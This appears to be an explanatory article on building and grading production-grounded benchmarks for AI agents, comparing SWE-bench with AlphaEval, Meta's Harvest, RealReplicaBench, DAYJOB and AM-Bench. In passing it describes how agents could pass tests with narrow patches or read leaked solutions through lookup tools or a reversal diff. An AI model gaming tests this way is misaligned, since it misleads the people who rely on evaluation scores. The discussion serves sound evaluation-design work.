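# Evaluating AI agents on production tasks: how the tests are built and graded, and how their results differ from curated benchmarks

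## What production-grounded evaluation is and when it is needed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a file system, a browser or a terminal. A user might ask it to fix a bug or write an investment report. The model reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, until it delivers the finished work. The harness, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, context and instructions and decides when the model stops. An agent product is a harness that a company sells or distributes for use, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together, as Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. A configuration is one model running in one version of one harness with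 given settings.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets people compare configurations on the same work. Most agent benchmarks are curated, meaning that researchers select tasks and clean them until each one is fully specified and a program can grade it. A production-grounded benchmark uses work that organisations or users actually give to agents, and its builders keep the difficulties of that work. For example, customers may leave requirements unstated, the facts may be split between a PDF and a spreadsheet, or the result may be a long document that only a specialist can judge. Advocates expect production-grounded benchmarks to give different results from curated ones, and they expect tests of whole agent products to show things that tests of models alone do not.

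### How a curated benchmark works: SWE-bench

The standard example of a curated benchmark for agents is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss open-source code. Users report bugs or request features there in "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that fails before a code change and passes after a correct one. This left 2,294 tasks.

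The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It returns a patch, which lists the lines to change. A program applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests, along with regression tests that passed before the patch. A task is resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on that set because of faulty tests and leaked answers, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Those who run the test take further precautions. According to the research group Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch gives the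 model a command line and editing tools inside an isolated Linux container, cuts off the network and deletes the later project history, which contains the human fix. This preparation lets other people rerun the test and lets a program grade every attempt the same way. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists benchmarks derived from SWE-bench for Java, for issues with images and for longer tasks.

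### Where production tasks differ

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents 94 tasks from seven companies. The tasks cover six occupational domains from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations: procurement and operations (23 tasks), finance and investment (22), healthcare and life sciences (16), and human resources, software engineering and technology research (11 each). The paper tests 14 configurations, built from six models and four agent products. Harvest, a second production-grounded benchmark, comes from Meta. Its 132 tasks, described in *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), are built from requests that Meta's developers had typed into a coding assistant.

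Evaluations differ in where their tasks come from. A GitHub issue is a real request, but its author wrote it in public, for other developers, about open-source code. Harvest's prompts went to an agent inside a company, and Jha and colleagues kept them word for word. AlphaEval's tasks were developed through about a month of meetings with each company.

Requests also vary in how much they leave out. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that SWE-bench tasks are tractable because of how they were selected, since each comes with a clearly written issue and a clean patch that was merged. For the Verified set, OpenAI's reviewers also filtered out issues that were too vague. Production requests are less clear. One Harvest prompt describes a search filter that "is not working properly" and points to a file to imitate, while others use internal nicknames for tools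 without explaining them. A hiring task in AlphaEval asks for "passion for cutting-edge technology". Customers also leave out rules they think too obvious to write down. These are implicit requirements, conditions that the result must meet although the written request does not state them. OpenAI's reviewers treated such gaps as defects, whereas Lu and colleagues consider them a large part of what makes the work hard and keep them on purpose.

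The inputs to SWE-bench are text and code. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, but only about 2% of the issues contain an image. In AlphaEval, roughly 42% of tasks involve PDFs and 21% involve structured data files. One procurement task combines an Excel catalogue of 2,000 circuit boards with a requirements document written in prose.

Output length differs most, at least in AlphaEval. Its deliverables, the finished work that a grader scores, include ten-page investment reports and complete mobile apps. In SWE-bench the deliverable is a patch, and the human-written patches change 33 lines on average. Harvest is similar to SWE-bench, with a median change of 39 lines. Lu and colleagues estimate, with help from experts, that a professional would need 2,420 hours for all 94 AlphaEval tasks, or about 26 hours each. The estimates vary widely, from under four hours for a hiring task to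 about 86 for a software engineering task.

Harvest also resembles SWE-bench in grading by tests alone. AlphaEval uses several grading methods. Some of its graders compare the output with a reference answer, which may be a known correct result or a past decision. Others use code to check constraints or automatically click through a finished app. For reports, it uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, usually against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Specialists at the partner companies helped set the criteria.

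Finally, the tasks and quality bar of a production-grounded evaluation can change over time, whereas the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified stay fixed. Several of AlphaEval's partner companies raised their quality bar during the project because agents had improved. Harvest's tasks change because Meta's codebase keeps growing. Old changes can no longer be removed cleanly from the code, so the curators have to replace the tasks that depended on them.

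Lu and colleagues put their own version of these differences into a table that compares AlphaEval with more than 90 benchmarks. It has seven yes-or-no columns:

- tasks from commercial deployments with paying customers
- inputs of several kinds
- deliberate underspecification
- three or more evaluation methods
- criteria validated with experts
- design for continuous change
- three or more professional domains

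Most of the other benchmarks get mostly crosses. This is weaker criticism than it looks, because Lu and colleagues chose columns for properties they had built AlphaEval to have. SWE-bench would do better on columns for the number of tasks or the exactness of grading. The results also depend on where the cut-offs are set. Two other benchmarks, xbench (recruitment and marketing) and AD-Bench (advertising analytics), also earn the tick for production. Read literally, the production criterion would exclude Harvest, because its users are Meta's own developers and not paying customers. It would also exclude many real agents. In a survey of people who build deployed agents, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025, *Measuring Agents in Production*) found that 52% of the systems mainly served the company's own employees.

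### Finished work can still be production work

Production-grounded tests can also be retrospective, so the broader contrast that Lu and colleagues draw with existing benchmarks does not hold as stated. They argue that existing benchmarks are retrospective because researchers pick finished work and design a test around it, whereas AlphaEval starts from what companies currently need. But in AlphaEval's own hiring task, the agent reads 24 résumés and picks six candidates, and the grader compares its choice with interview decisions the company had already made. In Harvest, which is entirely retrospective, Jha and colleagues take a code change that a developer and an agent produced and Meta merged, remove it from the codebase, and give a new agent the original prompt.

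The practical reason is that a grader needs something to compare the output with, and a decision somebody has already made and faced the consequences of is usually the easiest trustworthy answer to get. "Retrospective" describes when the work happened, and "production" describes whose work it was and how much of its original messiness the benchmark keeps, so a benchmark can be both. It can also be close to production in one respect and far from it in another. Harvest, for example, has authentic prompts but purely automatic grading. Anyone judging a published benchmark should therefore check each property separately and give little weight to the label.

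### The evidence of need

Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies in December 2025 and January 2026, asking whether they felt confident, after each model update or prompt change, that the new version was better. Seventeen (63%) reported low confidence and two reported no confidence. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. Only three had a structured test set with automated grading, and at 19 the developers did the testing alongside their other work.

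The survey covered only companies with ties to a startup accelerator, and 23 of the 50 invited did not answer. The answer categories also seem to combine a company's confidence with whether it has a reliable evaluation system. Lu and colleagues describe high confidence as "with established evaluation systems" and low confidence as "lacking reliable evaluation mechanisms". If respondents saw that wording, a company that tested thoroughly but was still unsure had no suitable answer. The survey is decent evidence that small AI companies often work without reliable evaluation, but weaker evidence that a better benchmark would fix this.

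Pan and colleagues looked at more established systems between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 evaluated their agents without any benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who answered the question used human checking. The interviews explain why benchmarks are scarce. Regulated industries have no public data, so a team may spend months collecting and labelling its own. Some vendors customise the agent for each client, and no single test fits all of them. (The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and the Americas, and Pan and colleagues themselves warn against reading the percentages as fixed prevalence rates.)

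This finding shows a gap, but it also shows that 15 teams got an agent into production or a pilot without a benchmark. They could do so partly because people supervised the agents closely. Of the surveyed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. An expert who approves every output is already evaluating the agent, though this is expensive. The case for a benchmark gets stronger as the expert reviews fewer outputs.

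For a lot of work, there is hardly any existing benchmark a company could use. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks in total) to the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. To save cost, the model read only a sample of tasks from the larger benchmarks. On a sample of the results, human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. By the researchers' estimate, management work is 88% digital but accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but accounts for 0.3%.

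So a law firm learns little about its own work from public scores. But this is an argument for wider coverage, which a curated legal benchmark would also help provide. AlphaEval has no legal tasks either. The argument for production grounding specifically depends on the differences described above and on whether they change the results.

### A/B tests, shadow deployment and offline benchmarks

A team whose agent is already in use can test a new version in three ways. In an A/B test, some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the team compares outcomes such as how many tasks users complete. In a shadow deployment, the new version works on live requests alongside the old one, but users see only the old version's results. In an offline benchmark, the team runs the new version on stored tasks and grades the output, without involving users.

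| Method | What it costs | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Days or weeks of traffic; some users may get a worse agent; covers only changes the team is willing to release | A significant change, with enough users and an outcome that shows up soon |
| Shadow deployment | A second run of each request; results that nobody can reproduce exactly; no user reaction to measure | A last check on live requests before users see the new version |
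| Offline benchmark | Work to build it and keep it current; false confidence if the tasks do not match real use | Frequent comparisons of models, prompts or harness versions before release |

Only the A/B test measures what users actually do, which is a strong reason to prefer it where it is feasible, but often it isn't. A company with a few dozen business clients will wait a very long time for a significant result. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose mistakes surface only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. An A/B test of that agent would be slow and would expose real patients to the worse version's mistakes.

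Shadow deployment spares the users, but Jha and colleagues object that both the model's outputs and the state of the environment vary from run to run, so a team cannot repeat last week's comparison with this week's candidate. The design also means that someone still has to grade the outputs, since no user acts on them. Actions such as sending emails or writing to a database cannot be done twice, so the team has to block or simulate them, which makes the test slightly different from the real task.

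An offline benchmark can start small. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to an agent have large effects that a small set will catch. It also says that teams get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition before they build a benchmark. Small differences are harder to detect. Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each on Harvest's 132 tasks. The best three finished within about one percentage point of each other, with overlapping ranges, and the other two trailed clearly. Meta can rule out two models from these results, but to choose among the other three it would need to run an A/B test or simply compare prices.

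A team needs a production-grounded offline benchmark if its work differs enough from the public tests. SWE-bench and its successors are fairly close to the work of an agent that fixes bugs in open-source Python projects. Meta's developers work mostly in other languages, especially Hack, which SWE-bench does not cover, and they ask for refactoring and new features more often than for bug fixes. Public scores were therefore a poor guide for Meta, and it made sense for the company to build its own test.

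## Collecting tasks from real work

A team building its own benchmark has three main ways to get tasks. It can meet with companies and turn their work into tasks, as AlphaEval did. It can extract requests from the logs of an agent already in use, as Meta did for Harvest. Or it can commission professionals to write tasks from their own experience. Each method leaves out a lot of real work, and what it leaves out differs from what it keeps, so readers need to know roughly what is missing to interpret a score.

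### Partner companies

Lu and colleagues divide the construction of AlphaEval into four stages: partner engagement, requirement elicitation, task formalisation and iterative validation.

In the engagement stage of AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues looked for companies with real requirements that end in long deliverables, agents that help bring in revenue, varied inputs, experts who could help define good work, and a willingness to share anonymised data. Partners had to meet as many of these criteria as possible. Some qualified because their own staff do work that an agent could do, such as a technology news outlet that writes in-depth industry analysis. Such work is a reasonable source of tasks, but using it is hard to reconcile with their statement that every AlphaEval task comes from an active commercial deployment.

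The month of meetings with each company goes into elicitation. It takes this long because a company's first description of its work tends to leave out the hard part. One partner handled clinical trial data. In a trial, staff record each patient's data on a case report form, and the trial's protocol fixes when the patient has to come in for visits. The partner first said that it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, which sounds like a formatting job. The meetings showed that the work was a chain of reasoning with four layers:

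1. identify which phase of the trial a piece of information belongs to
2. extract the rules that say what triggers what
3. map the information to the right fields of the form
4. check the result against the trial's constraints

If the builders had written a task from the partner's first sentence, they would have tested file conversion.

The next step is to agree on scope, since a whole workflow is often too long to test in one piece. For the clinical work, the choice was between building the complete form and calculating the visit windows, the range of dates allowed for each visit. Ten AlphaEval tasks use visit windows. In the published example, from a lung cancer trial, the agent receives a patient's screening date and the visit rules, calculates the dates of the later visits, and works out what changes if the patient comes on a different day. This keeps much of the difficult reasoning and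 gives answers that a grader can check. However, the agent receives the rules already in JSON, so the task no longer includes the conversion that the partner originally asked for.

The last step of elicitation is establishing the reference answers. Often no standard answer exists, so the partner's experts have to supply or approve one. Where they can, Lu and colleagues use decisions the business actually made, such as the interview decisions behind the hiring task.

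In the formalisation stage, the partners themselves write the tasks into a standard package, which they receive in advance. It contains these files:

- `query.md` holds the request, with as much or as little detail as the company would normally give.
- `task.yaml` holds settings such as the task's name, domain, difficulty, type of evaluation and time limit. The hiring task allows ten minutes and 100 turns.
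- `files/` holds the raw inputs, in this case 24 résumés as PDFs and photographs.
- `.eval/rubric.py` is the program that grades the output and returns a number between 0 and 1. It can combine several kinds of check.
- `ground_truth.json` holds the reference answer, if the task has one.

To run a task, the framework puts the input files in an isolated container, gives the agent the text of `query.md`, and passes the agent's output to the grader. The format is simple enough that a company could copy it without using AlphaEval's software.

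In the validation stage, Lu and colleagues ran current agents on the draft tasks and reviewed the results with the partner, usually for three or four rounds, to make sure the company would accept work that received a high score.

Collecting tasks this way mainly takes expert time. Lu and colleagues don't report what it cost in money, but a month of regular meetings with each of seven companies produced 94 tasks, or about 13 per company. The tasks cover far fewer kinds of work, and four kinds make up 55 of the 94. Twenty tasks ask the agent to choose circuit boards from a catalogue, 14 ask for a market research report in a fixed format, 11 are résumé screenings and ten are visit-window calculations. Reusing a workflow makes economic sense, because once the builders understand it and have a grader for it, adding another set of inputs takes little work. But as a result, a month with a company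 produces a detailed test of one or two workflows and provides little evidence about the rest of its work.

The partner also decides which workflows to show. Lu and colleagues found companies reluctant to share grading criteria that contain competitive knowledge, so the most valuable work is probably under-represented. They also preferred companies whose agents already earn money, which favoured work that agents do at least well enough to sell. A company that gave up on an agent because it was useless would have been a poor partner by these criteria, though its tasks would have been very informative.

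### Usage logs

Meta has the opposite problem, with far more requests than anyone could read. Jha and colleagues built REAP, an automatic pipeline that narrows tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. The changes come from the logs of one internal coding assistant, which records when a developer keeps AI-written code in a change that Meta later merges. This record lets REAP connect the change to the conversation that led to it.

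REAP first drops every change that came from more than one conversation, because no single request would explain it. For Harvest, Jha and colleagues also kept only single-turn conversations, in which the developer typed one request and the agent wrote the code without further feedback. Three filters that need little compute then check the request itself.

One filter removes requests that leak the answer. Meta's agents can look up past code changes, and blocking this tool would break their normal work. If a request said something like "address the CI failure on diff D123", an agent could open D123 and read the solution, so REAP discards any request that mentions the solution. Another filter removes automatic messages, such as standard prompts to summarise a conversation. The remaining filter is a classifier that judges whether tests could check the work. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5)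 reads up to 4,000 characters of the request, without seeing any code, and assigns it to one of 17 types. Jha and colleagues decided in advance which types count as testable, including bug fixes, new features and refactoring but not documentation, explanations of code or purely visual changes.

Next, REAP has to recreate the situation before the developer's change. SWE-bench does this by going back to an old version of the project. That doesn't work at Meta, where all the code sits in one huge shared repository. The search tools there index only the latest version, and old compilers expire after somewhere between 30 days and a year. So REAP backs out the solution by reversing this one change in today's code, and the agent works in the current codebase with one fix or feature missing. Changes that no longer reverse cleanly drop out. (The method has a trap that other builders should know about.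 The reversal is itself a recent change, and its mirror image is the solution. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool showing the agent the latest local changes could give the answer away.)

REAP then takes the tests that a service at Meta predicts a change is likely to affect, and keeps those that passed when they last ran and that nobody has marked as unreliable. This list is deliberately broad, so a second classifier, also based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the change and each test's source code to remove irrelevant tests. A similar name alone does not make a test relevant; the change must modify the test, the test must run the changed code directly or through other code, or it must be in the same or a directly related test file.

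Finally, REAP runs each remaining test three times on the code without the solution. Only the third result counts, because the first two runs warm up Meta's build system, which often fails before it has finished setting up the test environment. If the third run fails and the log contains no known technical error, REAP accepts the test as fail-to-pass. It doesn't rerun the test with the solution, since it only considered tests that already passed with it. This check is weaker than the phrase "three-run check" suggests, because a test that fails at random could still fail on the third run and be accepted.

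To check the two classifiers, two of the paper's authors labelled samples by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. The testability classifier agreed with their consensus on 87 of 100 requests. Three of the 50 requests it accepted were untestable, and ten of the 50 it rejected were testable, including requests like "Can you add some logs", which it misclassified as investigations. Jha and colleagues are right that wrong rejections are the safer kind of error, since losing a good task does less harm than keeping a bad one. But the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected requests. If the classifier rejects many more requests than it accepts in daily use, and one in five of those rejections is wrong, it discards many testable requests and keeps a smaller share of them than the reported 82%.

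The relevance classifier agreed with the two authors' consensus on 86% of 50 pairs of changes and tests. Three of the 25 tests it kept were irrelevant, and four of the 25 it dropped were relevant. The authors agreed on only 70% of these pairs before they talked, so their consensus is not a very firm standard.

#### Why relevance comes before execution

An earlier version of REAP's pipeline ran all the candidate tests once and checked their relevance afterwards. In a build system as large as Meta's, a single run often fails because it times out or runs out of memory. The test then looks like a fail-to-pass test even though it has nothing to do with the change. When an agent later attempts the task, the test passes even if the agent has done nothing, which raises the solve rate. Running every candidate several times would catch these cases but would be far too slow. A relevance check needs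 no test runs, so doing it first shortens the list enough to make repeated runs practical.

On the same source data, the old order gave 108 tasks and the new order gave 132. The new order kept 95 of the 108 and added 37 others, including the first tasks in Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript. The reason for the increase is less clear. Letting in bad tests should have made the old list longer, and both orders ended with the three-run check. Presumably the single early run also lost some good tests, such as when a crash left no usable result.

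#### What Harvest contains and how models did

The most common language in Harvest is Hack, which Meta developed, followed by Python and C++. Jha and colleagues call Hack's share a majority in one place and a plurality in another. No type of task makes up more than a quarter of the benchmark. Many requests tell the agent to find an existing example in the code and apply the same pattern elsewhere. Others point to a file containing a plan, or ask the agent to submit the change and assign reviewers.

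Most of the solutions are small, but the largest is 77,879 lines and pulls the average up to about 700. At least half of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so an agent could pass with a narrow patch that misses what the developer wanted. Jha and colleagues think this happens rarely, because the relevance filter ties each test to the changed code, but they say ruling it out would take code review or a comparison with the original solution.

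The five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Harvest cannot rank the top three, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower. The leading models reached similar scores in different ways. Shell commands made up 56% of Gemini's tool calls, while GPT-5.4 relied more on search. A harness with more tools also solved more tasks. All five models are now several releases old, so the gaps between their scores are more useful than the scores themselves.

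A top score of 58% is lower than one might expect, given that an agent had already written code for each of these exact requests and Meta had merged the result, perhaps after the developer edited it. Missing information may explain part of this. Developers often have unfinished changes on their own machines when they type a request, and Harvest does not restore them, though Jha and colleagues plan to add this. Some failures may therefore come from the reconstruction of the task rather than from the agent.

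A pipeline like REAP needs no manual labelling once it is built, and Meta can rerun it whenever it needs fresh tasks. But it requires a heavily used agent, records of which AI-written code survives, and a large collection of automatic tests. Most of the companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed are far from having all three.

#### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

Alibaba's international trade platform built RealReplicaBench, a set of e-commerce tasks, from logs of its own agent, Accio Work. A Chinese technology blogger, 数字生命卡兹克, describes the process in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低* (roughly, "A counterintuitive truth: agents still have a low success rate in real work"). The team extracted 200,000 workflows from about 1.6 million complete conversations with the agent, then condensed them into about 2,000 with high commercial value. It kept the 107 that it could reproduce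 and whose results it could judge clearly.

In one of these tasks, a purchasing manager called Dana returns after a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent has to work out the latest requirements for a laptop stand from ten of the emails, find the cheapest qualified supplier out of 20, and flag three suspicious messages that ask for payments to go to a new account. The inbox also contains four groups of suppliers with confusingly similar names. All of this could happen to a real purchasing manager, but having so many traps in one inbox suggests that the builders designed it that way.

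Harvest keeps one developer's exact words and the real code around them, while RealReplicaBench keeps the pattern of a common job and seems to rebuild the details. Rebuilding the details allows other people to use the benchmark. Alibaba's team has published RealReplicaBench, whereas Meta cannot release Harvest because it contains the company's private code. But outsiders have to trust the Alibaba team's judgement about what a typical case looks like.

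A task counts as solved only if every check passes, and Dana's task has 42 checks in 23 groups. According to 数字生命卡兹克, Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks, 65 of 107, and only one other model solved more than half. The top scores of 58% on Harvest and 61% on RealReplicaBench are close only by coincidence, because the models, tasks and pass rules all differ.

### Commissioned experts

A team with neither partners nor logs can ask professionals to supply tasks. Three benchmarks do this, and they ask for rather different things.

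GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its 1,320 tasks are based on the work of experienced professionals, and each comes with a detailed brief. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) examined the 220 public tasks. Their requests average 337 words, and 43% of the tasks have no input file. Expert graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified.

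Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, ask for finished projects. Experts upload work that took them days or weeks, and each proposal has to pass five gates:

1. An advisory committee of practitioners recruits specialists, so that every field has some.
2. The expert submits a description, the input files, the software that a professional would use, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it. AI tools help to fill in missing parts.
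3. Reviewers accept the proposal or ask for revisions, as they would with a conference paper.
4. Engineers turn it into a runnable task with a grading program and test it. If they find gaps, it goes back to the expert.
5. A committee of experts checks that the reference output is correct, that the grader is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the agent gets enough context.

This process had produced 1,490 task instances by June 2026, but 323 of them had not yet passed the last gate. Outside contributors submitted 960 of the instances, and the other 530 were commissioned. An instance is one runnable case with its own inputs, and one machining workflow accounts for 18 of them. In their conclusion, Sun and colleagues also give 960 as the number of different workflows, so it's hard to tell how many distinct pieces of work the benchmark contains.

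DAYJOB comes from Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and testing AI models. It has 130 tasks, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance, and each imitates a short message from a colleague with a folder of files. Professionals with first-hand experience of the work wrote the tasks, including a senior portfolio manager and a paediatric endocrinologist, and every task went through three layers of review for correctness, completeness and solvability. These tasks are less closely tied to production than uploaded projects are, because someone who knows a job well can write a convincing task about something that never happened. Finley and colleagues don't report how much the professionals earned or how many tasks the reviewers rejected. The cost must be considerable, since the task writers estimate that a professional would need around 15 hours just to solve a typical task.

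When tasks are commissioned, the benchmark's builder decides how much help the agent gets. DAYJOB's healthcare requests average 49 words, and one is simply for "a brief document for this case" for a hospital meeting about cases that went badly. The agent has to find what matters in about 20 files, some of them irrelevant. In GDPval the agent usually gets one file or none, and the request explains what to do. Finley and colleagues note that GDPval's builders found GPT-5 did worse when the requests left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. Two benchmarks based on the same professional's work could therefore give quite different scores if one gives the agent more help.

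Experts who write a test also tend to include a problem for the agent to find. In one DAYJOB task, a fund company asks whether it can send a new client its first reports. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding of about $260,000 appears as $26 million. An urgent-care task contains a probable misdiagnosis. These mistakes are realistic, but nobody knows how many ordinary requests contain one, and an agent that treated everything as suspicious might score unfairly well. DAYJOB partly prevents this by penalising false alarms. An attempt must meet every criterion to pass, so an agent fails the fund task if it says that another share price, which is correct, is wrong. This makes the task fairer, but a hospital or a bank still can't learn from the results how often its own staff would run into such a problem.

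### Why "from production" does not mean representative

None of these benchmarks is representative of the mix of work people give to agents, because each has filters that remove some kinds of work more than others.

| Benchmark | Filter | Work that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEval | Companies choose what to share | Confidential work; jobs at which agents have already failed |
| AlphaEval | The task must run in an isolated container | Steps that depend on the company's own software |
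| Harvest | One request leads to one merged change | Debugging over several exchanges; requests that came to nothing |
| Harvest | Tests can check the result | Documentation, visual changes, writing new tests |
| Harvest | The change reverses cleanly | Work on code that other people have since altered |
| Harvest | A relevant test fails without the change | Many deletions of unused code; some new features |
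| RealReplicaBench | High commercial value | Frequent chores that are worth little individually |
| Agents' Last Exam | Substantial work with a checkable result | Small edits; open-ended design |
| DAYJOB | The files contain everything necessary | Jobs where a professional would first ask a question |

All three routes require a checkable result, and this requirement can change the work as well as select it. For example, Sun and colleagues would reject a proposal to design a role-playing game with monsters because it has no objective target. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, since software can compare the copy with the original. The second task is much easier to grade, but few clients would probably pay for it.

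Broad coverage does not make a benchmark representative of real work either. Agents' Last Exam has tasks in all 55 of its fields, which helps find weak spots. But its builders set out to fill every field, so the number of tasks in a field does not reflect how much of that work exists or how often people give it to agents.

The bias can go in either direction, so readers can't adjust for it in the same way every time. Jha and colleagues think their filters probably favour cleaner and better-specified requests, which would make Harvest easier than Meta's real traffic. A benchmark that admits only long or commercially valuable jobs may well be harder than ordinary requests. A solve rate of 58% on Harvest is good evidence about small, testable code changes at Meta, but it doesn't imply that 58% of all requests to the assistant will succeed.

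Builders could easily make this bias visible by publishing how many tasks each filter removes. Jha and colleagues give only rough totals for the start and the end, so an outsider can't tell whether the testability classifier or the reversal step removes more tasks. Builders could also compare the mix of task types before and after filtering, which would be easy for Meta because REAP already sorts requests into 17 types. Those who work with partner companies could ask which workflows the companies held back and why.

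The most informative check is to run the agent on requests that the benchmark's filters rejected. A team could pick 50 of them at random and have a colleague who knows the work judge the results by hand. Fifty are too few for a precise score, but enough to show whether the agent does much worse on these requests than on those in the benchmark.

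## Keeping implicit requirements and realistic conditions while keeping the task fair

Filling every gap in a real request removes the difficulty that Lu and colleagues wanted to keep. But failing an agent for breaking a rule it had no way of finding is arbitrary, so the benchmark's builder has to decide which gaps to leave.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote several versions of 48 computer tasks. In one version, they left out a restriction, such as which data the agent may open, but still graded the agent on it. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of these runs, slightly more often than with full instructions, but no run both finished the work and obeyed the hidden restriction. That zero is a legitimate finding for Huang and colleagues, who wanted to measure the effect of the omission, but the score would be useless for comparing agents because it was the same for all 20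 configurations.

### A test for fairness

A requirement can generally stay unstated if a competent professional who is new to the company, with the same files and access as the agent, could discover it from the files, from the norms of the field, or by asking. Otherwise, the builder should add it to the request or stop grading it. The test assumes a newcomer because long-time employees know a lot that no agent could find out.

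What the evaluation has to supply depends on where the answer lies.

| Where the answer lies | Example | What the evaluation must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Another document | A file that shows how a broken search filter should work | The document, somewhere the agent can find it |
| Professional convention | Clinical practice standards that a trial task takes for granted | Evidence that professionals outside the company follow the convention |
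| A colleague | Which of two sales databases is the official one | Somebody to ask, or credit for asking |
| Nowhere | The personal taste of one hiring manager | A clearer request, or a grader that accepts every reasonable choice |

Conventions are the hardest to judge, because the experts who wrote the task have known them for years and can't easily tell which are obvious to others. A builder can give the request and the files to two professionals from other companies and ask what a good result must contain. Requirements that both name are safe to leave out of the request. A requirement that neither names is probably specific to the experts' own company, and the builder should put it in one of the files.

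AlphaEval's hiring task is a borderline case. A recruiter can check from a résumé whether a candidate has done an internship of more than three months, but the required "passion" for technology is a matter of opinion. Having another recruiter attempt the task could show how much of the company's choice can be inferred from the résumés. If that recruiter matched only four of the company's six picks, it would be unreasonable to fail an agent for also matching four.

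Meta's Harvest benchmark has many requirements of the recoverable kind. Jha and colleagues read all 132 of its prompts and described four patterns. More than half of the prompts show at least one of them:

- **Company context.** Developers use internal names and refer to earlier code changes by number, without explanation. The answers are in Meta's own records, so the agent needs working search tools.
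- **Debugging something that broke.** The developer describes a fault that an earlier change introduced and wants the agent to find the cause before fixing it. Most of the missing information is in the code.
- **Following a pattern.** One prompt asks for a new type wherever `anonymizedType` appears and names two existing types to copy. It doesn't list the places, but the agent can search for them.
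- **Actions in the developer's tools.** If a prompt points to a plan file, the file has to exist in the test environment. Tests of the code also can't tell whether the agent picked sensible reviewers, so that part of a request goes ungraded.

Jha and colleagues also tried giving the agent developer-written files describing coding conventions and the build system. With a basic harness, the files raised the solve rate by 6.4 percentage points. With a harness that had better search and diagnostic tools, they didn't help and may have hurt slightly. This suggests that the agent could already find most of what it needed with the stronger harness, so leaving these conventions out of the prompt was fair in that setup.

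The merged code behind each Harvest prompt also makes it likely that the request was workable. But some tested details may not be recoverable, since the developer's own edits or unfinished work may have supplied them.

### Experiments that take information away

AM-Bench tests the effect of vague requests by varying the wording of the same tasks. This effect is hard to learn from comparing two benchmarks, since their tasks differ in many other ways. Each AM-Bench task has a full version and six others, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for "a suitable summary" when the goal is ambiguous, and names the file without saying what to produce when the goal is missing. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, or 20,160 runs in total.

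Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same configuration's average on the full version of that task.

| Version of the task | Success, no answers | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
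| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are generous because they assume that one question recovers all the missing information. They are still far below 76.5%, mostly because agents rarely asked. Agents asked in roughly 9% to 11% of the underspecified runs with three of the harnesses, and in 27% with the fourth, NullClaw.

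The kind of gap also affects how agents fail. When the goal was unclear, they often didn't finish. When the context was ambiguous, they used about 70% more tokens than on the full version, perhaps because they were searching through possible sources. When a constraint was unclear, they usually finished the job but violated the constraint, which is worse in practice because the result looks complete.

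Some of these failures come from tasks that would not pass the fairness test. No professional could guess that a user who only names a file wants a line count. The drop from 76.5% to 12.5% is good evidence that leaving out the goal hurts performance, but it doesn't show that the agents handled the situation badly, because an agent that sensibly stopped and asked still failed.

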